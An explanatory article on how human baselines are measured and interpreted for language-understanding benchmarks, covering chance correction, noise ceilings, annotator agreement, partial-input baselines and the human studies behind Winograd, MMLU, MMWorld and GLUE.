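# Human baselines for language-understanding benchmarks: how to show that a task is hard yet solvable by people

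## What is a human baseline?

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on a benchmark under stated conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a fixed way of marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. In a language-understanding benchmark, the system reads a piece of text and answers something about it. Designers give the same questions to people mainly to find out whether they have right answers that a reader can find. If every person fails the test too, the machines' failure shows little, because the questions may be bad.

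Here is an invented item of the usual sort:

> Priya left her umbrella at the office on Monday. It was raining on Tuesday morning, so she borrowed her brother's for the walk to work, and that evening she had two to carry home.
>
> Where was Priya's own umbrella on Monday night?
>
> A. At home
> B. At the office
> C. At her brother's house
> D. On the train

The answer key lists B for this item, so a system that picks B gets the mark. Researchers also call the key's entries gold labels. A system's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the key, so 130 matches out of 200 items gives an accuracy of 65%. Answers are compared only with the key, so if it lists C by mistake, readers who correctly pick B will lose the mark.

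Suppose thirty undergraduates take a benchmark's 200 items and average 92%. That average is a human baseline, but it means little without a description of who took the test and under what conditions. Thirty students with plenty of time might score quite differently from thirty crowd workers, who are paid per task on an online platform and may be rushing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Qualifications matter less for everyday language understanding than for virology, but the rest of the list applies equally to language-understanding benchmarks.

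### Taking the guessing out of a score

The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on four-choice questions and 50% on two-choice ones. Where the number of options varies, the chance level is the average across the questions. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) used 108 questions about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Of these, 74 had two options, 27 had three, 4 had four and 3 had five. Someone guessing at random can expect 74/2 + 27/3 + 4/4 + 3/5 = 47.6 right answers, or 44%.

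A program that ignores the text can often beat random guessing. If one answer is more common in the key than the others, the program can give that answer every time and score that answer's share of the key. *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, describes a 2009 competition in which systems had to say whether a text supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open. In the key, 50% of the answers were "supported", 35% "open" and 15% "contradicted". Guessing at random among the three scores 33% on average, while always answering "supported" scores 50%. The median entry scored 52%, which is 19 points above random guessing but only two points above always answering "supported".

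A simple formula puts scores from tests with different chance levels on one scale. Write *a* for accuracy and *c* for the chance level, both as fractions. The chance-corrected score is

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

The formula comes from a crude model of a test-taker who knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives the expression above. A score of 0 means the person did no better than guessing, and 1 means a perfect score. A clearly negative score means that something is leading people to choose answers other than those in the key, which is worth investigating.

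On four-choice questions, correcting for chance turns one group's accuracy of 34% into (0.34 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.12 and another's 65% into (0.65 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.53. The second group's raw accuracy is a little less than twice the first's, but its corrected score is more than four times as high. Guessing accounts for most of the first group's correct answers.

People can guess after ruling out some options, so it is too simple to assume that they either know an answer or guess blindly. A person who can always rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two will score 50% on average, which gives a corrected score of 0.33, without knowing a single answer. The corrected score is therefore a better guide to how far a group is above guessing than to how many answers it knows. When one answer is correct much more often than the others, *c* can instead be the score from always choosing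 the most common answer. For the median entry of 2009, that change lowers the corrected score from 0.28 to 0.04.

### The top of the scale

A reader who answers every question correctly may still score below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes and some questions have more than one defensible answer. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a reader could expect. If the key is wrong on 10 of 200 items, for example, that reader scores 95%.

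Davis and colleagues found a small example of this when they tested nine people on a set of 89 questions. On one question, only four of the nine gave the answer the designers intended, and Davis and colleagues remarked that calling the other answers wrong was probably not reasonable. A model that agreed with the majority would still lose the mark, which is worth about 1.1 percentage points on a test of that length. Estimating the ceiling of a whole benchmark is harder, because a mismatch with the answer key can just as easily come from the reader's mistake as from an error in the key.

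Headroom is the distance between the best model's score and the noise ceiling, the highest score that would still be meaningful. Designers often use the human baseline as a rough substitute for that ceiling. People make mistakes, get bored and misread instructions, so the ceiling may be well above their score. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. Benchmarks can lose headroom quickly. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) judged in *SuperGLUE* that GLUE, a set of nine language tasks then little more than a year old, was no longer a suitable measure of progress once a model had passed its human baseline.

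### Labelling, agreement and rating

People contribute to a benchmark at several stages, and the numbers this produces are easy to confuse. The textual entailment competitions, which began in 2005, illustrate the differences well because their organisers documented each step.

Each item in the textual entailment competitions pairs a text with a short hypothesis, and the system decides whether the hypothesis follows from the text. One text reads "Cavern Club sessions paid the Beatles £15 evenings and £5 lunchtime." The hypothesis is that the Beatles performed at the Cavern Club at lunchtime, and the answer key marks it true. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2005), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, defined entailment as what a reader can infer from the text "as would typically be interpreted by people". The right answer therefore depends on how ordinary readers interpret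 the text, so building the answer key required asking some of them.

The person who wrote each pair labelled it true or false, and a second judge then labelled it without seeing the context for the first label. The two agreed on roughly 80% of pairs, and the organisers discarded the rest. One organiser then reviewed the remaining pairs and removed a further 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial. The final answer key had 567 pairs for developing systems and 800 for testing them.

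Neither this labelling nor the 80% agreement between annotators is a human baseline, because nobody had yet taken the test. A few of the researchers who entered the competition then did, judging pairs themselves and comparing their answers with the finished key. One team matched the key on 95% of the whole test set, another on 96% of about a third of it, and a third team on 91% of a sample of the development pairs. These results are human baselines, though they weren't called that, and they come from only a few specialists. The competing systems mostly scored between 50% and 60%, while answering "true" every time would score 50%.

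The 80% agreement figure covers every pair the writers produced, including muddled ones, while the 95% human score covers only the pairs that survived the filter. Anyone who mistook the agreement figure for the human score would have declared a system with 80% accuracy equal to people, who were getting around 95% on the test. It is also possible to overestimate human performance. If annotators create the answer key and the organisers drop every item on which they disagree, those same annotators will always score 100% against it, so their score does not measure how hard the questions are.

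*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) lists together agreement figures of 80% for the first round of these competitions, 89.2% for the second, 87.8% for the third and 97.02% for the fifth. These figures do not all measure the same thing, so the overall rise does not necessarily mean that annotators got better.

*The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) reports that two annotators agreed 87.8% of the time on average. Three people judged each text pair, and the organisers removed the 19.2% of pairs on which the three did not all agree. When one of three people dissents on a yes-or-no question, two of the three annotator pairings disagree, so an average disagreement of 12.2% per pairing implies that about 18% of the items are in dispute, which is close to the share removed.

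Both this round and the first also have a kappa, which is the chance-corrected score calculated from agreement instead of accuracy. Two people who label a balanced true-or-false set at random will agree half the time, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.6, and 87.8% gives about 0.75.

The 97.02% from the fifth round is a kappa, written as a percentage. Bentivogli and colleagues report it for a separate pilot task, in which systems searched whole news articles for sentences that supported a given statement, and they calculated it after the annotators had corrected their slips. Only 800 of the 17,280 judgments in that test set were "yes". Two people who said "yes" at random to 4.6% of the sentences would agree about 91% of the time, so raw agreement would have been nearly useless and kappa was the sensible choice. But this kappa is not directly comparable with the 80% and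 87.8%. On the judgments where at least one annotator had said "yes", the same annotators agreed 91.83% of the time.

People also rate what models write. Researchers commonly call this "human evaluation", a term that is easily confused with a human baseline. A person who gives a model's summary four points out of five is measuring the model, and the rating doesn't show how well that person would have summarised the article. Such ratings matter most for tasks with no answer key. Wang and colleagues included only tasks with an automatic score that tracks human judgments of quality in their benchmark, and noted that some text-generation tasks fail that condition.

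### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The entailment organisers got their human scores more or less by accident, whereas David Bender set out to get one. In 2015 he published a paper on establishing a human baseline for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed a few years earlier as a replacement for the Turing test.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and that difference changes what a pronoun refers to. A standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that this random choice blocks a class of shortcuts. A rule such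 as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" is right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other, so it has exactly a 50% chance of working.

The designers assumed that human readers would score close to 100%, and that a machine would have to do the same to claim human-level ability. This was a guess, though a reasonable one, because they had written the sentences to be effortless for people. Bender gave 40 questions each to 403 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. According to Davis and colleagues, the workers spent about 15 seconds on each question and got 92.1% right. Corrected for the 50% chance level, their score is 0.84.

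So people scored far above chance but somewhat short of perfect. Part of the shortfall may come from unfamiliar concepts in the sentences. Isaak and Michael, in *A Data-Driven Metric of Hardness for WSC Sentences*, report Bender's observation that some people did not know some of the concepts, and that people more familiar with them tended to score higher. Missing a question for that reason shows a gap in general knowledge rather than a failure to understand a pronoun.

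The 2016 study by Davis and colleagues got a result similar to Bender's with very different participants. Most of the 21 were computer science students, and 14 were not native English speakers. Their answers to the 108 pronoun questions matched the designers' 91% of the time, with individual scores ranging from 76% to 100%. Based on both studies, Davis and colleagues proposed 90% as a conservative threshold for "near human" performance in that year's competition, well below the near-perfect score that the designers had first expected.

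The researchers then chose the 60 pronoun questions for the competition's first round, largely by how well their participants had agreed on them. The participants' answers to those 60 matched the designers' 96.75% of the time, but the researchers warned that this figure was not statistically sound. Because the same answers had helped to pick the questions, a new group would probably have scored somewhat lower. This did not affect the result in 2016, when the best of six systems scored 58%. In November 2019, however, a model reached 90.1% on an older public set of 273 Winograd sentences.

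## What must human scores show before a task counts as hard yet solvable?

In the Winograd studies, people gave the intended answer more than 90% of the time, while the best system in the 2016 competition managed 58%. Benchmark designers look for this pattern because it supports an argument that the task is hard yet solvable. The argument has three premises:

- People who did not write the answer key reach its answers independently, and far more often than by chance. This makes the task solvable.
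- A weaker answerer (a model, an untrained person or a person in a hurry) falls well short of them. This makes the task hard.
- The difference between the two comes from the ability that the task is meant to test.

Many benchmark papers offer no evidence that people can do the task. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that present a human baseline and 305 that do not.

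### Can people find the answers?

If five people independently answer a four-choice question and all pick the option in the key, chance is an unlikely explanation, because blind guessers would do that only about once in a thousand questions. Usually the text led them to the answer, but they could also share a mistake with whoever wrote the key. This risk hardly matters for everyday language. The textual entailment organisers, for example, defined the right answer by how people typically interpret a text. In medicine or physics, popular beliefs are often false, so agreement among untrained people is poor evidence that an answer is right. For questions in these fields, designers need experts who reach the answer independently.

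A high average can also hide bad questions. If everyone matches the answer key on 184 of 200 questions and nobody matches it on the other 16, the human baseline is 92%, but there is no evidence that anyone can find the answers to those 16. Designers therefore need to show that people can solve each question, and must decide how many people have to solve it before it counts as solvable.

The ARC-AGI puzzles show how much that choice matters. Their designers wanted tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, though the puzzles don't use language. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers tested every puzzle in the second version on a pool of more than 400 untrained people to make sure that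 100% were solvable. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports that roughly 75% of individual participants solved each one. Both figures can be right, because a puzzle can be solvable even if a quarter of the people who try it fail.

A puzzle that only some people solve can reasonably count as solvable if nobody could solve it by luck. The answer to a grid puzzle can have 900 cells in ten colours, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the person found the rule. The same standard would be useless for four-choice questions, because if ten people guess at random, there is a 94% chance that at least one picks the keyed option, even if the question is nonsense.

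### Hard for whom?

Some tasks are easy for most people but hard for machines. Wang and colleagues wanted SuperGLUE's tasks to be beyond the systems of the time but "solvable by most college-educated English speakers". The original ARC-AGI puzzles take a person about 30 seconds each, but the winning program in a 2020 competition solved only about 20% of them. The best models now solve more than 96%. This kind of difficulty depends on what machines can do at the time, so it can disappear within a few years.

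Other tasks are hard for outsiders but doable by experts, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. A task can also be hard for people in a hurry but doable with more time, like the questions about long texts in QuALITY. Evidence that a task is hard in one way does not show that it is hard in another. Crowd workers may fail an anatomy question because they never studied anatomy, while a model trained on anatomy textbooks answers it easily. A model can also process a long story in seconds, so it may do well on questions that hurried people miss.

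A low model score can also be misleading, because the way researchers run a test may hold the model back. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzles, consists of small games without instructions. The foundation reported that people could solve all of them, while the most capable models at the time scored below 1% in March 2026. The two figures are not on the same scale, because the human figure counts games solved, whereas a model's score also depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condense a long history. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

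ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 62.7% in the standard set-up by September 2026. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% in a different set-up. The March scores did show that the games were hard for models under the official test's conditions, but a claim that a task is hard for models should state those conditions, as a human baseline should.

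Some designers make sure their benchmark is hard by collecting questions that a current model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that this is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Any model that makes mistakes will fail a test made only of those mistakes. Filtering this way also tends to eliminate coverage of whole skills that the model already has, and a new model can then rank first by making different mistakes rather than fewer.

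Keeping only the questions that a model misses also concentrates errors in the answer key. Suppose designers start with 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key. A model answers 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so it misses 95. It also misses the 50 faulty ones, because the key marks its correct answers wrong. The filtered set then has 145 questions, and the key is wrong on 34% of them, up from 5%. The model's failures cannot reveal this, but a human test could, because even a perfect reader would score only 66%.

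### The four outcomes

Human and model scores can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| People | Models | What the scores support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The task is solvable, and hard for these models | Whether the test's settings held the models back |
| High | High | The task is solvable, and not hard for these models | Whether people and models used the intended ability or clues in the wording |
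| Low | High | The key follows some pattern that models can find | Whether these people lacked knowledge or effort, or the models used clues or had the answers in their training data |
| Low | Low | Very little | Whether the task is hard, badly written or wrongly keyed |

When people score low and models score high, often the questions are sound and the people lacked the knowledge. But models can match the answer key in other ways. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that a system can learn accidental regularities shared by a benchmark's training and test questions, which a person taking the test has no way to learn. If annotators made the same kind of mistake in both sets, a model can learn to reproduce it.

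Benchmark questions may also have been in the models' training data. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on four medical benchmarks. The strongest models could reconstruct about 25% of the questions from their four answer options alone. They may have inferred some of these questions from the options, but one would also expect this result if the models had been trained on the benchmarks.

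When people and models both score low, the task may be hard or it may be broken. On a four-choice test, people who know 20% of the answers and guess the rest will score 40% on average. People who know every answer will also score 40% if the key is wrong on 60% of the questions. Few benchmarks are that bad, but milder mixtures of ignorance, unclear wording and key errors can produce the same score. To find the cause, someone has to examine the questions or find better-qualified people who score high.

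### MMLU's two human figures

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for medical licensing and graduate admission exams. Mechanical Turk workers without special training scored 34.5%, or only 0.13 after correction for chance. The paper estimates "expert-level accuracy" at 89.8%.

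Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% expert score without having a group of experts take the test. They looked up the 95th-percentile scores on the real exams behind the questions, such as around 87% on the US medical licensing exams. Where they could not find such a score, they made "an educated guess". They then combined these numbers into a single estimate for the whole benchmark.

MMLU's 89.8% estimate describes an expert who is near the top in medicine, law, physics and dozens of other subjects at once. No such person exists, but a team of specialists could take the test one subject at a time. The bigger problem is that errors in MMLU's own questions could not have lowered the estimate. If one in ten of the recorded answers were wrong, real specialists would lose up to ten points, but the estimate would still be 89.8%. *From Small to Large* notes that MMLU does contain errors,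 so the 89.8% is a rough guess at how well specialists would do on an error-free version of the test.

The strongest version of GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%. Both measured scores were therefore low, and on their own they could not show that MMLU was hard rather than faulty. Many of the questions came from material for exams that thousands of candidates pass, which is decent indirect evidence that people could answer most of the test. It is much weaker evidence for a ceiling of 89.8%, so a score of 91% would not show that a model had outperformed experts.

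### When low human scores pass for difficulty

MMWorld is a benchmark of questions about videos from seven fields, including sports, business and medicine. Random guessing scores 26%. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported that three sets of crowd workers scored 33%, 38% and 35%. Students from their campus then answered the questions for 75 of the videos and scored 43.8%, while GPT-4V and Gemini Pro scored 48.8% and 48.1%. The researchers wrote that this outcome "underscores the challenging nature of the dataset", and explained that the questions often need specialist knowledge that their human test-takers lacked.

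This may be right, but no specialists took the test to confirm it. The results by field support it in some places and not in others:

| Field | Students | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and sports | 31% | 30% | 29% |
| Business | 60% | 89% | 81% |
| Science | 42% | 69% | 69% |
| Health and medicine | 49% | 80% | 80% |
| Physical tasks, such as assembling furniture | 56% | 38% | 51% |
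| Technology and engineering | 50% | 69% | 80% |

In business and medicine, both models matched the key at least 80% of the time, so the key is probably mostly sound, and lack of knowledge is a good explanation for the students' lower scores. On the physical tasks, the students did better than either model, which is the pattern designers hope for. In art and sports, the students and both models all scored within about six points of the 25% chance level. Those questions could be very hard, unclear or wrongly keyed. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later got 55% on the full set of art and sports questions, so at least some of them seem answerable. The overall averages give art and sports a lot of weight, which is why the students appear so close to the models.

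Low effort may also explain the crowd workers' scores. They earned $0.20 per assignment, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay has depressed human scores on other benchmarks.

MMWorld's difficulty labels have a related problem. The benchmark labels a question "easy" if all three crowd workers got it right and "expert" if none did. But three people who guess blindly on a four-choice question will all miss it 42% of the time. A question with a wrong answer in the key is also likely to be labeled "expert". The paper's documentation answers "No" to a standard question about whether the dataset contains any errors or noise.

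Four of the models scored below chance, which the paper counts as a further sign of difficulty. But random guessing would score about 26% however hard the questions were. A score well below that suggests that the model refuses to answer, gives answers that the scoring method can't match to an option, or picks wrong options more often than chance. At least for Otter, one of the four, the scoring method explains much of the low score, since it scored 16% under one method of matching its output to the options and 35% under another.

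### When chance is too low a floor

A test-taker who sees only part of an item may score well above chance. Researchers check for this with partial-input tests, in which they hide the passage or the question from a model and score the answers it gives using the rest.

The best-known example is SNLI, a large set of textual entailment items. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, the true sentence says that at least three people are on the dock. The one that might be true says that she is supporting her family, and the false one says that she is *not* taking money for the sticks. Workers who write in a hurry habitually make sentences true by being vague, uncertain by adding a purpose, and false by adding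 "not" or "nobody".

These habits make many answers easy to guess. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program that used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each sentence, without the caption. It classified 67% of the SNLI sentences correctly, whereas always giving the most common answer scores 34%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it scored 52% to 54%, compared with 35% for the most common answer.

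Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found the same weakness more widely. Without seeing the passage, their model did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten entailment datasets, and on one it beat the best published system. It did no better than that guess on a pronoun dataset much like the Winograd schemas. They recommended that researchers use the partial-input score as the baseline wherever it is higher than the score from guessing the most common answer.

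Using that floor can lower a chance-corrected score a lot. The best full system that Gururangan and colleagues tested on SNLI scored 86.5%. Its corrected score is 0.79 when *c* is the score from always giving the most common answer, but 0.59 when *c* is the partial-input score. The full system scored 93.4% on the test items that the simple program had got right and 72.7% on the rest, so part of its apparent ability to compare two sentences was probably sensitivity to giveaway words.

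Models can also answer some items in newer benchmarks without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option from the options alone. It scored 39% on new items from MMLU, above the 34.5% that crowd workers got with the questions in front of them. The model had practised on many sets of options from the same source and learned what right answers tend to look like. The workers had no such practice, so their lower score doesn't mean that they ignored the questions. Chance may therefore be a fair floor for people but too low for models.

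Adding options does not necessarily help. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four, and a model wrote the extra wrong ones. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but the score with the question hidden was 41%, slightly higher than on MMLU. The machine-written options may be easier to tell apart from the right answer.

A partial-input test can also miss clues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets with trivial patterns that a model can find only when given both parts of an item. A model given one part fails, so the dataset appears free of clues. In SNLI, a few simple patterns in the captions were enough to solve 15% of the items that researchers had considered hard.

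A high partial-input score does not prove that a model given the full question relies on the same clues. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that models given the full input, with edited passages, often answered correctly even when the giveaway words pointed to a different answer. The paper treats a high partial-input score as a warning that models might be ignoring the passage, a possibility that researchers then need to check.

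Choosing the right answer without seeing the question can even take skill. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave reasoning models only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. In their written reasoning, the models often tried to guess the missing question and then answer it. When they did this, their guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where they chose the right option and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one.

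Other successes came from shortcuts. One question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, a model picked the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong. Someone who can read the question would easily answer both versions.

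## How were people measured on GLUE and SuperGLUE?

GLUE opened in 2018 without a common human baseline for its nine tasks. By May 24, 2019, the best average score had risen from 70.0 to 83.9, and it was unclear how much room for improvement remained. Earlier papers had reported human scores for some of the tasks, but each used its own method. Nangia and Bowman tested people on all nine tasks with a single method, which was later adapted for SuperGLUE.

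"Human vs. Muppet" compared people with two models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned first from a large body of text and then from examples of each task, a step called fine-tuning. BigBird, better known as MT-DNN, was Microsoft's variant of BERT and learned several of the tasks together.

### Training and testing the workers

The workers came from Hybrid, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk. For each task, a worker read brief instructions and answered 20 training examples, five to a page, with a button on each page that revealed the correct answers. Workers who scored below 65% could not go on to the test. Nangia and Bowman kept this threshold low because they only wanted to encourage a reasonable effort. A stricter one would have been of little use, since workers could change their answers after seeing the correct ones.

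The instructions put each task into everyday terms. In CoLA, for example, a system has to judge whether sentences from linguistics publications are acceptable English. The workers instead had to decide whether the person who said each sentence was a native speaker. They could also check a page of common questions to see if a task's answers were evenly balanced.

The researchers drew 500 random items from each task's test set, and five workers answered each item. WNLI's test set has only 147 items, and they used 145 of them because they lost two to an error in preparing the data. They used the test sets rather than the public development sets because leaderboard scores come from the test sets, and because the two differ in character on some tasks. GLUE's organisers did the scoring because they keep the test answers private.

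The group's answer to each item was the majority vote, which usually scores somewhat higher than a typical individual. On MultiNLI, which has three possible answers, about 2% of items ended in a tie, and the researchers took whichever tied answer was more common in the development set. For the one task that asks for a similarity rating, they averaged the five ratings. Pay averaged about $17 an hour for the test and $7.60 for the training.

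### Results by task

On GLUE, people averaged 87.1, BigBird 83.9 and BERT 80.5. For tasks with two metrics, GLUE uses their average as the task's score, and so does the table here.

| Task | What the test-taker judges | Training examples | People | BERT | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
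| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 83.6 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| QQP | Whether two Quora questions are duplicates | 364,000 | 70.0 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| MultiNLI | Whether a text supports a statement | 393,000 | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 108,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Whether a text supports a statement | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
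| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |

People were ahead of both models on six tasks and behind on three. Their biggest lead was on WNLI, which turns Winograd schemas into entailment items. For example, one item requires deciding whether "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry" implies that Joan was hungry. Both models scored 65.1%, the same score a program would get by always giving the most common answer. If that score is treated as chance level, the chance-corrected score is 0 for the models and 0.88 for people.

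No system on the leaderboard had beaten that floor, and several papers had suggested that their scores were low because the task was broken. The human score of 95.9% is good evidence against this, because ordinary readers found nearly all the answers in the test set. But the models did face an obstacle that people did not. Wang and colleagues explain that sentences from WNLI's training set often reappear in its development set with the opposite answer, so a model that memorised its training examples could score far below chance there.

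WNLI, with its 145 questions about pronouns, also accounted for people's overall lead over BigBird. People led by 30.8 points on this task, which added 3.4 points to their average because GLUE weights its nine tasks equally. Their overall lead was only 3.2 points. On the other eight tasks, BigBird averaged 86.2 and people 85.9.

On QQP the result went the other way. The workers matched the key on 80.4% of question pairs, BERT on 89.3%. QQP's other metric, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the pairs called duplicates that are duplicates in the key, with recall *R*, the share of the key's duplicates that the test-taker finds:

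$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

At judging whether two questions are duplicates, people's F1 was 59.5 and BERT's was 72.1. This is probably because the answer key follows a definition of "duplicate" that is hard to guess, rather than because BERT understands questions about beach resorts and job interviews better than people do. The key treats a question about how to know you're in love as a duplicate of one about telling love from attraction. But it treats a question about which European countries give Indian citizens a mostly free university education as different from one about which countries give Indian students a free education. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the material behind the dataset and could not infer simple instructions from the examples. Their workers had to learn the definition from 20 examples, while BERT had 364,000.

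### Why the estimate is conservative

Nangia and Bowman call their human baseline of 87.1 conservative, meaning that people could probably do better. Their crowd workers were not experts and had little practice, so a model that scores above 87.1 may still be below what people can achieve.

On CoLA, the crowd workers' score can be checked against earlier expert judgments. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced the dataset in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* and had five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, judge 200 of its sentences. The students' majority vote scored 71.3, compared with 66.4 for the crowd workers.

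These scores are not percentages of correct answers. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so always answering "acceptable" would give an accuracy of about 70%. To avoid rewarding this, the task uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of sentences correctly judged acceptable and unacceptable, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers wrongly judged so, then

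$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement with the answer key, and judgments unrelated to the key average 0. GLUE multiplies the result by 100. A reader who misjudges 14 of 140 acceptable sentences and 14 of 60 unacceptable ones is right 86% of the time and has an MCC of 0.67, close to the crowd workers' score. The PhD students' majority judgment was right on 87% of sentences, so the two groups may have been only a point or two apart in accuracy.

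The students and the crowd workers judged different sentences, and 200 is a small sample, so chance may account for part of the 4.9-point gap in MCC. If the gap is real, how much room models have left to improve depends heavily on which group is used as the baseline. BigBird scored 65.4 on CoLA, one point below the crowd workers but nearly six below the students.

The students agreed with their own majority 93% of the time, but that majority contradicted 13% of CoLA's labels. Warstadt and colleagues attributed one or two of those 13 percentage points to software misreading scanned sentences, and the rest to missing context and dialect differences.

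### Items on which all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman rescored people and BERT on only the items where all five workers had given the same answer, to find out whether people were losing marks because the items were hard or because the instructions were vague. People's average rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's from 80.5 to 83.5, so the gap widened from 6.6 to 10.2 points.

They reasoned that workers disagree for two reasons. Some items are difficult or ambiguous, and removing them should help BERT as well as people. On others, workers can't tell how the task's designers wanted them to answer. Removing those should help people much more, because BERT has learned the designers' habits from thousands of examples. On QQP and MRPC, the two tasks about whether two texts mean the same thing, people did gain more. Their accuracy rose by 9.0 points on QQP, compared with 3.2 for BERT, and by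 9.4 points on MRPC, compared with 3.5 for BERT, which put people ahead on MRPC. Nangia and Bowman took these two results as support for the view that imprecise guidelines had lowered the human scores.

However, the items were selected partly on the basis of the participants' answers, as with the 60 Winograd questions from 2016. That alone would probably raise the human score more than BERT's, even if every instruction were clear. The wider gap is therefore weak evidence that the instructions were at fault, and 93.7 should not replace 87.1 as the human baseline.

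On QQP, a gap remained even when all five workers agreed. Their answers matched the key only 89.4% of the time, while BERT's matched it 92.5% of the time on the same items. On about one in ten of these pairs, then, five people independently chose the same answer and it differed from the key. This is more likely to come from a different idea of what counts as a duplicate than from random mistakes. BERT's higher score suggests that the key's standard is consistent enough to learn from examples.

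### BERT with less training data

The other follow-up tested how much BERT's performance depended on its training examples. Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned the same model again on at most 5,000, 1,000 and 500 examples per task and kept the test sets the same. Its average score fell from 80.5 to 75.8, 70.7 and 68.5, respectively. This separates the effect of training on the task from what BERT had already learned about English.

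With 5,000 training examples, BERT still scored higher than people on QQP and MRPC. With 1,000 or fewer, people scored higher on all nine tasks. BERT's score on MultiNLI fell from 86.3 with the full training set to 62.4 with 500 examples. Its score on QNLI fell only from 92.7 to 85.7, perhaps because QNLI's sentences come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pretraining data.

A comparison between two GLUE tasks supports the same explanation. MultiNLI and RTE both ask whether a text supports a statement, and people scored about the same on them. BERT scored 16 points lower on RTE, which has less than 1% as many training examples, than on MultiNLI. The gap was much smaller for BigBird, which could carry over what it learned from MultiNLI.

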